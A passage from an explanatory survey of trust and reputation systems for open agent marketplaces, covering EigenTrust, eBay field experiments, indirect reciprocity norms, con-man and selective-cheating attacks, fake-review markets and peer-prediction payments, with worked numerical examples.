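Here t is the list of all peers' scores, and C′t gives each peer the sum of the ratings it has received, each multiplied by the score of the peer that gave it. The list p divides one unit of trust among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much they count. A peer that has rated nobody passes its trust to the pre-trusted peers.

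A peer's score is the share of time that a random walker would spend at that peer, as in PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. At each step, the walker jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability a. Otherwise, it moves to a peer that the current peer has rated, and is more likely to move to one with a higher rating.

### A worked example

Suppose A is the only pre-trusted peer and splits its trust equally between B and C, as above. B gives all its trust to A, while C and D vouch only for each other. With a = 0.2 and all the trust starting at A, the first round leaves A with 0.2 and gives B and C 0.4 each. After the second round, A has 0.52, B and C have 0.08 each, and D has 0.32. The scores eventually settle at the values in the first row of the table.

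| Setting | A | B | C | D | C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 59% |
| a = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 29% |
| a = 0.2, A trusts only B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

C and D end up with most of the trust because the walker, once it reaches C, can leave the pair only by jumping back to A. If a were 0, it could never leave, and the pair would end up with all the trust. If C and D rated nobody instead of praising each other, their trust would flow back to A, and with a = 0.2 the pair would hold only 22 per cent.

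Raising a to 0.5 halves the pair's share because the walker jumps back sooner, but it also makes the scores depend more on A's opinion and less on everyone else's. Cutting the link from A to C works much better, because no trust then reaches the pair, however highly C and D rate each other. To profit from collusion, they first have to earn the trust of someone the pre-trusted peers trust, directly or through others.

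The choice of pre-trusted peers is therefore crucial. If D were one of them, the walker would keep jumping back into the pair. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few and making sure that none belongs to a group of colluders. Relying on pre-trusted peers reintroduces a small central authority, which the system was meant to do without.

### The file-sharing simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks, most of which had 63 good peers, including three that were pre-trusted. The malicious peers connected themselves to the best-connected peers to receive many requests. Good peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5 per cent of the time.

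If everyone downloads from the peer with the highest trust score that has the file, that peer earns still more trust and ends up serving nearly every request it can answer. The peers therefore chose at random, with chances proportional to the scores, except that 10 per cent of the time they chose a peer with a score of zero. This let newcomers build up a reputation. In a small network without malicious peers, the busiest peer handled only 8 per cent of the downloads.

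When the malicious peers made up 40 per cent of the network, always supplied fakes and vouched for one another, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10 per cent with it. Vouching for one another gained them almost nothing over acting alone, but it would have raised their scores considerably if there had been no pre-trusted peers.

In a network with 53 good and 20 malicious peers, the malicious peers did the most harm when they supplied real files for half of the requests, which made 28 per cent of all downloads fake. However, this strategy requires them to serve many real files, which is what they want to prevent.

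Malicious peers were even more efficient when they divided the work. Some supplied only real files and used the trust they earned to vouch for others that supplied only fakes. By supplying 500 real files, the group got about 5,000 fakes into circulation, twice as many as by mixing real and fake files. EigenTrust assumes that peers who supply real files also give honest ratings, which these peers did not. TRAVOS and Huynh's version of FIRE could in principle catch them, since both judge a witness by its reports alone.

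### One score for everybody, or one for each asker

A global score lets every peer, including one that has just arrived, use the whole network's experience. When Huynh and colleagues replaced up to 5 per cent of the buyers in each round, new buyers that used SPORAS chose well from the start. FIRE did slightly worse than in a stable market, but it still beat SPORAS overall.

A shared score requires everyone to accept the way it is computed. SPORAS needs a trusted server. EigenTrust spreads the work among the peers, assigning several at random to compute each score and resolving disagreements by majority vote. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores stabilized in fewer than ten rounds of messages. But Kamvar and colleagues note that a group with more than 40 per cent of the peers could corrupt the votes, and one party might reach that share by running many fake peers.

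A global score also hides differences between the agents asking for it. This hardly matters for fake files, which are fake for everyone. It matters more for translations, because buyers need different levels of quality. EigenTrust and FIRE were each tested in a simulation that suited their design. In EigenTrust's simulation, a file was either real or fake, while in FIRE's, service depended on who was asking.

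EigenTrust scores are harder to use for deciding whether to buy at all. They add up to 1 across the network, so an agent can use them to rank peers but not to estimate how likely any peer is to deliver. Even if every peer cheated, the scores would still produce a ranking. C's score of 0.33 in the example does not mean that a third of its files are good.

Personal scores suit the asker better but take more work to compute. With FIRE's settings, a single witness search can reach 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 agents, and the buyer has to repeat it for every seller it is considering. A buyer with few contacts may find no witnesses. One could also make EigenTrust personal by sending the walker back to whoever is asking instead of to A. In the worked example with a = 0.2, C and D would then hold 47 per cent of the trust from B's point of view and all of it from C's. However highly C and D rated each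 other, they would not affect the scores computed for a peer that had no path to them. But 1,000 peers would need 1,000 separate calculations.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest a compromise that uses fewer resources, in which a peer takes a weighted average of the global scores and its own ratings. It can then avoid a peer that has served it badly, even if that peer serves everyone else well.

The choice also affects how strongly reputation deters cheating. If a seller has one global score, it risks losing business across the whole market whenever it cheats, as long as the victims report it. If each buyer listens only to its own contacts, the seller can cheat a few isolated buyers and lose little more than their orders.

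## When does reputation make honest behaviour pay?

A trust score helps a buyer predict what a seller will do. It can also change what the seller does, but only if the seller would lose more from a bad score than it would gain by cheating.

Suppose a seller can gain g by cheating on one order, for instance by keeping the money and sending gibberish. As long as it stays honest, its good name earns it a premium π on every later order, through higher prices or more work. Once it cheats, the premium is gone for good. The seller values the next order at δ times the present one. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next order. The lost premiums are therefore worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ ÷ (1 − δ). Honesty pays if

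δπ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ g

or, rearranged, if δ is at least g ÷ (g + π). If the seller is patient and δ reflects only the chance of another order, then δ ÷ (1 − δ) is the number of further orders it can expect. That number has to be at least g ÷ π.

| Situation | Lowest δ at which honesty pays | Further orders the seller must expect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating gains 10, the premium is 1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Only half of the later partners hear of the cheating | 0.95 | 20 |
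| The seller can cheat five buyers in a row before word gets out | 0.98 | 52 |
| A job comes up on which cheating gains 100 | 0.99 | 100 |

A buyer can use the condition to decide how much to entrust to a seller. With a δ of 0.95 and a premium of 1, the seller's reputation is worth 19 to it, so an order on which it could gain 50 by cheating is too large. But the buyer has to guess δ. If a seller's operator plans to shut it down next week, its δ is close to zero, even though its record looks the same as before.

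*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) draws on a 1983 paper by Carl Shapiro to argue that a good reputation must earn at least what it cost to build, and that losing it must cost more than cheating brings in. If buyers paid newcomers as much as established sellers, a cheat could return under a new name and lose nothing.

### What a good name was worth on eBay

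Resnick and colleagues measured the premium in the first randomised field experiment on an Internet reputation system. One of them, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards, with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. Swanson assembled 200 pairs of postcard lots, matched by subject and value. He sold one lot of each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names that started with no ratings. He kept the packaging, shipping and service the same under every name. He listed the two lots of a pair in different weeks and varied the layout, so that buyers would not notice the experiment.

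Over twelve weeks, 63 per cent of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56 per cent of those listed under the new names. Allowing for unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more under the established name, or about $1.20 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 19 per cent. Some of the premium may have come from old customers who trusted Swanson from experience, since they bid more often on lots under his established name than on the others.

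In a second experiment, the team gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings for goods that were not as described. These names sold 14 of 35 lots, while new names without negative ratings sold 16 of 35 matching lots, and prices did not measurably differ. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score shown with each listing and never opened the detailed ratings. They cite Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

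As a rough calculation, suppose a dealer could gain $15 by keeping both the payment and the cards. If a single theft destroyed a premium of $1.20 per sale, honesty would pay for any dealer who expected about a dozen more sales. If the dealer could rob ten buyers before the premium disappeared, honesty would pay only for a dealer who expected almost 130 more. Swanson listed dozens of items a week, so even 130 sales would take only a month or two. The same premium would not deter somebody clearing out an attic, who has few future sales to lose. Resnick and colleagues did not know how often a seller could cheat before ruining a strong reputation, so they could not determine whether the premium was large enough.

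### Reputations that fade

A very good reputation itself creates a temptation to cut corners, because one bad outcome hardly damages it. Suppose buyers think a seller is either careful by nature, with 90 per cent good deliveries, or a corner-cutter, with 50 per cent. If they consider both equally likely, one bad delivery lowers their belief that the seller is careful from 50 to 17 per cent. If they are 99 per cent sure the seller is careful, the same delivery lowers that belief only to 95 per cent.

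A corner-cutter that has built up such a reputation can therefore start to save effort, and buyers will put the first failures down to bad luck. After about nine careless orders, however, buyers in this example will typically be back to 50 per cent. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved a general version of this in 2004. When buyers see only noisy outcomes, a seller cannot forever maintain a false reputation for being honest by nature, and buyers eventually learn what kind of seller it is. The seller may still behave well after that if it fears losing future orders, but it can no longer profit from the buyers' mistaken belief.

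This gives a designer another reason to give old ratings less weight. A seller with a secure reputation then has more to lose from each lapse, but the score also becomes noisier, so honest sellers lose more from bad luck.

### Helping a stranger

Self-protection is reason enough for a buyer to avoid a known cheat. In other settings, an agent has to give something up for a stranger who will never repay it. Researchers study these settings with the donation game, in which one agent, the donor, can give up c to provide another agent with a larger benefit b. For example, an agent with idle capacity might spend computing time worth 1 to finish another agent's rush job worth 3. Everybody gains if everybody helps, but each donor saves c by refusing.

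Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a version in which agents alternate between giving and receiving and no two agents ever meet twice. A recipient cannot return the favour, so a donor's reward has to come from others who know that it helped. Biologists and economists call this indirect reciprocity. What self-interested agents will do depends on the information they have:

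- **A known last round.** Nobody helps. A donor in the last round has no future reward to protect, so it refuses. Help in the round before therefore earns nothing either, and the argument works its way back to the first round, even if everyone can see everything.
- **Private information.** If only the donor and the recipient know what happened, nobody helps, because no later partner can reward it.
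- **Public reports.** If the game has no known end and recipients truthfully report what donors did, agents can sustain cooperation as long as δ is at least c ÷ b.

The last condition follows from agents alternating roles. A donor that helps loses c now and receives b in the next round, which is worth δb today. Helping is worthwhile if δb is at least c, and the same calculation repeats every two rounds. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold for δ is about 0.33. This is far below the seller's 0.91 because the reward comes in the next round, is three times the cost, and depends on a report that reaches everyone.

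Cooperation is possible under this condition but not guaranteed. If all donors refuse regardless of what they hear, no single agent can gain by starting to help, so universal refusal is also stable. Whether a population helps or refuses depends on what its members expect of one another, which is why Zhu and colleagues then tested language-model agents.

### Can agents manage without shared records?

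The theory of public reports goes back to *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992), which extended the theory of long-term relationships to communities whose members keep changing partners. In such a community, other members punish an agent that cheats its partner. Kandori showed that patient agents can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each carries a label that records its standing and everyone updates the labels by the same rules.

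Kandori also found that a community can sometimes cooperate even if each member knows only its own experience. Pei (2023) describes the strategy, called contagion, in *Lecture 16* of a Northwestern University course. Every agent cooperates until it meets a partner that does not, and from then on it refuses to cooperate with anyone. The victim of a cheat refuses its next partner, that partner refuses another, and eventually the refusals reach the cheat. The number of refusers can at most double each round, so in a community of 1,000 it takes at least nine rounds to reach half the members.

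This differs from the private-information result of Zhu and colleagues because the games differ. Their agents never meet the same partner twice, which in an endless game requires an endless supply of partners. Kandori's agents belong to a fixed group, so the damage an agent causes comes back to it.

Contagion is a poor basis for a market, however, because one accidental failure eventually ends all cooperation. An agent that has just suffered a defection may also prefer to keep cooperating, since refusing would spread a breakdown that will hurt it later. Kandori's strategy overcomes this reluctance only if an agent loses a lot by cooperating with a defector, and in large groups the loss has to be implausibly high. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that sufficiently patient agents can avoid this problem. In one version, everyone observes a random signal that occasionally triggers an amnesty, which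 also lets the group recover from rare accidents. But Pei notes that if some agents always defect, the others may see no point in cooperating after an amnesty.

Contagion faces a further obstacle between buyers and sellers. A buyer cheated by its first seller will assume that most other sellers are still honest, so it keeps buying rather than lose good deals, and the contagion stops. Deb and González-Díaz found a strategy that works in large communities of very patient buyers and sellers, but it includes a long phase in which every seller cheats and the buyers buy anyway. Honesty therefore does not strictly require shared records, but the known strategies that work without them require behaviour that is unlikely from a pump firm.

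### Image scoring and the leading eight

Shared records help only if agents judge one another sensibly. Under image scoring, a rule Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, an agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses. Donors help only recipients whose scores are high enough.

Suppose agent D has refused to help several others and has a low score. B meets D and refuses to help it, as the rule requires, but B's own score falls. C later meets B, sees the low score and refuses, so C's score falls too, even though B and C only followed the rule. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that agents have no incentive to withhold help from a recipient with a low score if doing so harms their own reputation. A self-interested B would therefore help D, and D would escape punishment.

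Mistakes cause the same problem even when everyone means well. According to *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, when errors occur under image scoring, the only stable outcome is that everyone refuses to cooperate, unless observers use Bayes' rule to judge what they see.

The remedy is to consider who the recipient was. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* defines four well-known rules by the reputation that a donor gets in each case:

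| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, an agent that refuses to help a cheat keeps its good name. An agent that does help a cheat keeps its good name under Simple Standing but loses it under Stern Judging.

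Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for pairs of rules that sustain cooperation. The first rule gives the donor a good or bad reputation based on the donor's action, the donor's previous reputation and the recipient's reputation. Each of these has two possible values, so the rule must cover eight cases. The second rule specifies whether to help in each of the four combinations of donor and recipient reputation. This makes 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 possible pairs. Eight of them, the "leading eight", can maintain full cooperation and keep out agents that never help.

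All eight rules give the same verdict in five of the cases. Helping a good agent earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's standing was before. A good agent that refuses a bad one stays good. The rules differ only when a good agent helps a bad one, a bad agent helps a bad one, or a bad agent refuses a bad one. Each of these three cases has two possible verdicts, which gives eight rules. The five shared verdicts allow agents to punish a cheat without losing their own good reputation, and allow the cheat to regain its standing by helping a good agent.

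### When agents disagree about who is good

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that all agents hold the same opinion of any given agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as a central authority that notes everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations, but an open agent system has no such authority.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues removed this assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). In their main simulations, each of 50 agents kept its own list of good and bad agents. An agent saw 90 per cent of the interactions between others and misread 5 per cent of what it saw. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Agents could follow one of the leading eight, always help or always refuse, and they tended to copy agents with higher payoffs.

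Agents that always refused to help almost completely displaced those following four of the eight rules. Under a fifth rule, agents came to regard everyone as bad and stopped helping. Some cooperation survived only under the other three. The most successful of these, Consistent Standing, prevailed 89 per cent of the time. Even then, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of interactions that agents saw.

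If a donor wrongly believes that a recipient is bad, it refuses to help, and everyone who thinks well of the recipient then thinks badly of the donor. IST Austria's *No cooperation without open communication* (2018), a press release on the study, reports that under some rules one disagreement can split a population into two hostile groups. Stern Judging makes such a split permanent because each group considers its own members good and the others bad. Members therefore approve of refusing to help outsiders and disapprove of helping them, so they never see evidence of a mistake.

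Forgiveness does not solve the problem. When agents sometimes give a good mark where their rule calls for a bad one, they create new disagreements, because others who saw the same act may give it a bad mark. Schmid and colleagues had more success with finer scores. In their simulations, each agent scored every other from −5 to +5, moved the score up or down by one point after each observed act, and treated anyone at zero or above as good. One misread act then rarely changed how an agent treated another. With these scores, four of the leading eight cooperated well over 75 per cent of the time even when agents misread 10 per cent of what they saw.

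Under all four of these rules, a bad agent does not earn a good mark by refusing to help another bad agent. The other four let habitual cheats improve their reputations by refusing to help one another. Adding more steps to the rating scale did not always help, and an intermediate number gave the best results.

Agents could also share what they have observed. The IST Austria team found some numerical evidence that such communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. However, no agent in the simulations lied about what it had seen, and an agent that accepts reports from others also has to deal with false ones.

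Agents may do better to ignore outside information if it is too unreliable. In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) let simulated agents evolve to use either their own experience alone or others' experience as well. The agents came to use others' experience when that information was reliable and the same two agents met only a moderate number of times. When pairs met often and outside information was noisy, they relied on their own experience. Similarly, TRAVOS buyers consult witnesses only when they have too few records of their own.

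### Learning that honesty pays

An incentive affects an agent's conduct only if the agent can work out or learn the consequences of its actions. This is hard because the reward for helping one agent comes later, from another agent, after a third has judged the act. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed a single learning agent among others that followed fixed versions of Simple Standing or Stern Judging. When trained with standard methods, which rely on trying actions and observing the rewards, the agent ended up treating good and bad partners alike whenever the best policy was to distinguish between them.

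Lin and colleagues then had the agent model how the others judge and respond, and use that model to trace how each action affected the agent's own later rewards. The agent reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. The experiment shows that one agent can learn to adapt to an existing rule, but if every agent in a market were learning, they would first have to arrive at a rule. It also means that a seller may cheat even when the sum δπ ÷ (1 − δ) is well above g, because it never connected its lost orders with the manual it garbled months before.

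## How can known agents cheat a reputation system?

A seller that can work out how buyers compute reputation scores can plan its cheating around them, even if it never changes its name. It can also get other agents to make false reports about it or its rivals. Both attacks use only ordinary orders and reports.

### Building a record and spending it

The simplest plan is to behave well until the score is high, cheat once, rebuild the score and repeat. In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, Salehi-Abari and White (2010) calculated that under the beta model, a seller that wants to keep its score at T needs T ÷ (1 − T) honest orders for every dishonest one. This is 4 honest orders at a score of 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. The seller can continue like this forever without knowing anything about the buyer's settings.

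A seller that cheats on every tenth order still delivers nine times out of ten, so in a sense its score is still correct. But the buyer wrongly treats the failures as random when the seller chooses them. Suppose the seller earns a quarter of the price on an honest order and the full price on a dishonest one. It earns $250 from ten honest orders at $100 each, or $325 if it cheats on one of them. If the tenth order is worth $1,000 instead, the seller earns $475 in total by delivering all ten and $1,225 by cheating on the last.

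If a reputation system forgets old outcomes, a seller who cheats can need fewer honest orders to recover. A seller needs up to 19 honest orders to get back to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to +1 under REGRET, but only 10 under FIRE if a rating loses half its weight within about six orders.

In Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, every failure reduces the trust gained from later good orders and increases the penalty for the next failure. With one plausible choice of settings, their formulas require about 4 good orders to recover from the first failure, 8 from the second, 15 from the third, 30 from the fourth and 66 from the fifth. This stops the con man, but it treats accidents the same way, so an honest seller that fails once in twenty orders would soon be unable to recover between accidents.

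### Honest on small jobs, dishonest on large ones

Many systems count every order equally, whatever its value. Kerr (2007), in *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*, gives the example of a seller that completes five honest sales at $1 each and then steals $1,000. Five of its six ratings, or 83.3 per cent, are still positive.

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested this attack on five published systems in a simulated market with 100 buyers. A third of the 750 sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the attack. Sellers earned 25 per cent of the price on an honest sale. Buyers found out after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, and always told one another the truth.

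Two of the systems were TRAVOS and the beta reputation system. Tran and Cohen's model uses only the buyer's own experience, and Yu and Singh's adds reports from witnesses when the buyer has too little experience. The fifth, Basic Trunits, is Kerr and Cohen's own design. A market operator gives each seller a stock of trust units, and the seller can take an order only if it has enough units to cover the order's value.

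The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, so cheating pays wherever the figure is above 100.

| System | Cheating at random | Honest on small orders, cheating on large ones | Exploiting the delay in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 146 | 139 |
| Beta reputation system | 63 | 126 | 59 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 225 | 74 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 200 | 270 |
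| Basic Trunits | 0 | 35 | 101 |

TRAVOS did best of the four scoring systems against random cheating and worst against selective cheating. Kerr and Cohen suggest two reasons for the poor result. TRAVOS discounted buyers' reports, which only delayed useful warnings because every buyer was honest. Experienced TRAVOS buyers also stop consulting witnesses, so they had to discover for themselves that a seller had begun to cheat. Kerr and Cohen had not tuned the attacks, so a determined cheat might do better.

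The obvious defence is to weight each outcome by its value. In Kerr's example, the seller would then have $5 of good trade against $1,000 of bad, so its record would be less than 1 per cent positive. Basic Trunits works similarly, and selective cheats earned only 35 per cent of an honest seller's profit under it. But weighting by value also lets one invented order for a huge sum outweigh hundreds of real ones, so somebody has to check that the money changed hands.

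### Cheating before the reports arrive

A seller can also exploit the delay before buyers discover and report a theft. In Kerr and Cohen's version of this attack, the seller was honest for 45 days and then cheated for 15. Each theft earns four times the profit of an honest sale, so if sales stayed level, those 60 days would earn as much as 105 honest ones. The seller then dropped its account and opened another, so the last column of the table also reflects the use of new accounts. The beta system and TRAVOS resisted the attack because their buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to newcomers.

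Basic Trunits limits the damage by locking the units that back an order until the buyer reports, so the seller cannot use them for two orders at once. Its poor result here came largely from the free units it gave to new accounts. A seller with steady sales also accumulates more units than it needs, and can cheat with the surplus without hurting its normal business.

Other markets could use the same idea by capping the total value of a seller's unfinished orders. The cap should be low enough that cheating on all of them would gain the seller less than its reputation is worth to it. The cap would slow down honest sellers that are growing quickly.

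### A good name in the wrong skill

A buyer that keeps a separate score for each skill can be open to another attack. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) examined such scores using published results for 14 language-model agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps such as a phone and a payment service. A program checks whether each task succeeded. Always using the best agent overall gave an average score of 0.743, and using the best agent for each app gave 0.784.

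Separate scores leave less evidence for each skill, so Xia and Wang let the buyer borrow evidence from related skills at a reduced weight β:

score = (direct successes + β × related successes) ÷ (direct attempts + β × related attempts)

If β is 0.1, a seller that has translated one menu perfectly but never a contract scores 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1, for contracts. It ranks above a specialist that got 95 out of 100 contracts right and whose other work is no better. Lowering β or limiting how many menus count would not help, because β and the number of menus cancel out of the score.

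Xia and Wang simulated the attack with an agent that had a perfect record in a note-taking app and no ability to handle phone tasks. One success with notes was enough for it to be given the phone tasks. Routing regret, the gap in ability between the best available agent and the chosen one, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimating from the data how closely the skills were related did not help, because honest agents that were good with notes also tended to be good with phones.

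The defence that worked was to ignore an agent's record in other skills until it had a direct record in the skill being judged. The attacker could get around this by attempting one phone task and failing, but it then needed 64 successes with notes to win the phone tasks again. After two or more failed phone tasks, even 64 successes with notes were not enough.

This rule did not hurt honest agents in the test because they all had direct records for every app. In a real market, it would deny borrowed evidence to honest newcomers, who need it most. Adding the beta model's starting assumption of one success and one failure might be gentler. A single menu would then give a contract score of 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or 0.52, but 100 menus would still raise it to 0.92.

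### Praise rings and bad-mouthing

A program can check whether a phone task succeeded, but buyers of translations often have to rely on other buyers' reports. In a praise ring, also called ballot-stuffing, agents report good outcomes for one another, often for orders that never took place. In bad-mouthing, agents make false complaints to drive customers away from a rival.

A seller with 18 good reports and 2 bad ones has a beta score of 0.86. If a competitor files 20 false complaints, the score drops to 0.45, or only to 0.83 if each reporter counts once. eBay's feedback score applies this kind of limit by counting the different users who gave positive or negative ratings. EigenTrust also limits each peer's influence by normalising ratings.

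A cap also discards honest information, because a customer with 20 real complaints counts no more than a customer with one. It does little against a large group or one party with many accounts. Novotný and Zavoral, in *Resistance of Trust Management Systems Against Malicious Collectives*, simulated attacks by groups of malicious peers on five trust systems and found that most of the traditional ones were vulnerable.

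Markets can also require a real purchase before they accept a report. When eBay started its ratings in 1996, any member could rate any other, but by 2000 it accepted only ratings tied to a transaction. This makes false reports more expensive, though a seller may be willing to cover the cost.

### The market for fake reviews

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied Amazon sellers who bought fake reviews. The sellers recruited customers in private Facebook groups and gave them a full refund after they bought the product and posted a five-star review. For about 15 per cent of the products, sellers also paid a commission, averaging around $6. Because the customer had bought the product, Amazon marked the review as a verified purchase.

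On an average day in 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each. Research assistants joined groups and identified some 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. Most of these products were neither new nor badly rated, and they averaged 4.4 stars when He and colleagues first saw the sellers recruiting reviewers. Once recruitment began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week.

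When sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews for their products rose by about 70 per cent, and the rise was steepest for new products. This suggests that most of the sellers were hiding poor quality. In theory, fake reviews could be harmless if a seller with a good product bought them to attract its first customers and then kept its high rating by merit.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of the reviews for these products, compared with 23 per cent for similar products whose sellers He and colleagues had not seen recruiting reviewers. Half of the deletions took more than 53 days, whereas half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less, so the sellers had time to profit before the reviews disappeared. He and colleagues did not see Amazon ban the sellers or lower their products in its search results, either of which might have made the practice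 unprofitable.

### Retaliation and silence

Honest buyers can also distort a score by not leaving reports. Suppose a seller satisfies 80 of its 100 customers. If 56 of the satisfied customers and only 2 of the 20 dissatisfied ones leave a report, the seller's beta score is 0.95, compared with 0.79 if everyone had reported.

Buyers on eBay had a reason not to complain, because buyers and sellers rated each other and a seller could see a bad rating immediately and retaliate. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a negative, neutral or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85 per cent of cases. Sellers who answered a complaint with one of their own typically did so within a day, while those who left a negative rating after receiving a positive one typically took three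 days.

Retaliation occurred in only about 1 per cent of the transactions in which both sides left ratings, but the threat was enough to discourage complaints. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21 per cent of eBay transactions, yet two thirds of the users in their data had entirely positive records. Retaliation was also a bargaining tool, since the two sides could agree to withdraw their ratings.

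Bolton and colleagues considered two remedies for eBay. The first was simultaneous reporting, in which the site publishes neither rating until both sides have submitted theirs or a deadline has passed. RentACoder, a marketplace for programming work, adopted this in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The second was to let buyers add a detailed rating that sellers could not answer.

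They compared these remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. Under eBay's existing rules, the students realised 47 per cent of the possible gains from trade. The one-sided ratings increased these gains by 27 per cent. Simultaneous reporting increased them by 16 per cent, though this may have been chance, and made both sides less willing to leave ratings. In a real market, a dishonest seller could also hold back its own rating to keep a complaint hidden until the deadline.

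In spring 2007, eBay added one-sided, detailed ratings. Buyers could give a seller one to five stars on each of four criteria, and the seller saw only averages. About 15 per cent of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed ratings still left a positive public rating. Sellers gave these buyers a negative rating in return only 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent when the public rating was also negative. Sellers with good detailed ratings became more likely to sell their goods, and those with poor ones less likely.

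In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that poorly rated sellers tended to get better ratings after the change, though these were still lower than other sellers' ratings. Since the detailed ratings were already anonymous, this suggests that the sellers had improved their service.

In a laboratory study, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015, *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*) found that letting traders withdraw ratings by agreement led them to distort their ratings strategically and made them less trusting and less trustworthy.

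### Paying for honest reports

Protecting buyers from retaliation removes a reason to lie or keep quiet, but it does not give them a reason to make the effort to report. A market could pay for reports, but if it cannot check them, it will also pay for careless and false ones.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution called peer prediction. The market uses each buyer's report to predict the report of another buyer, the peer, who dealt with the same seller. It then pays the first buyer according to how accurate the prediction is.

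Suppose half of all sellers are careful and deliver good work 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are careless and do so 30 per cent of the time. A buyer that receives a good translation can conclude that the seller is probably careful, which makes the chance that the peer also received a good one 75 per cent. After a bad translation, that chance is 37.5 per cent. The market knows these figures too, so it treats a report of "good" as a 75 per cent forecast and a report of "bad" as a 37.5 per cent forecast. It then pays $1 minus the square of the forecast's error:

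| Buyer's report | Payment if the peer reports "good" | Payment if the peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $0.94 | $0.44 |
| Bad | $0.61 | $0.86 |

A buyer that has received a bad translation expects an honest peer to report "good" 37.5 per cent of the time. The buyer earns 77 cents on average if it reports "bad" and 63 cents if it lies. A buyer with a good translation also earns 14 cents more by telling the truth. The method therefore rewards honesty without anyone checking a translation, as long as the peer is honest too.

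It also requires that nobody has a stronger reason to lie. Bolton and colleagues note in their eBay study that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser did not consider retaliation. Bribes are another reason to lie. The products in the fake-review study cost $33 on average, and customers got that money back only after posting five stars. To outweigh a $33 bribe with the payment rule above, the market would have to set its highest and lowest payments about $117 apart.

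Colluding reporters can defeat the method. If all the buyers agree to report "good" whatever they receive, every report matches and each buyer earns 94 cents, compared with an average of 79 cents for honest reporting. Even if they all always reported "bad", they would earn 86 cents each. Nobody has a reason to break such an agreement, because a buyer that truthfully reports a bad translation while everyone else reports "good" gets 61 cents instead of 94.

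The ring does not have to include every buyer. If just over 30 per cent of the reports come from buyers that always say "good", any buyer with a bad translation can expect to earn more by lying. Choosing the peer at random helps only if the ring supplies a smaller share of the reports than that.

The market could sometimes replace the peer with a trusted translator who examines another delivery from the same seller. But if all the other buyers always reported "good", the market would have to do this for more than 70 per cent of reports before a buyer would earn more by reporting honestly. A market that could afford that many checks would have little need for the buyers' reports.

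## What happens when one party can hold many names?

A seller that keeps its name carries its record to every new buyer. In most open systems, though, registering another name takes seconds and costs almost nothing. A seller can therefore easily whitewash a bad record by returning under a new name, or mount a Sybil attack by posing as hundreds of agents at once.

### The price of a fresh name

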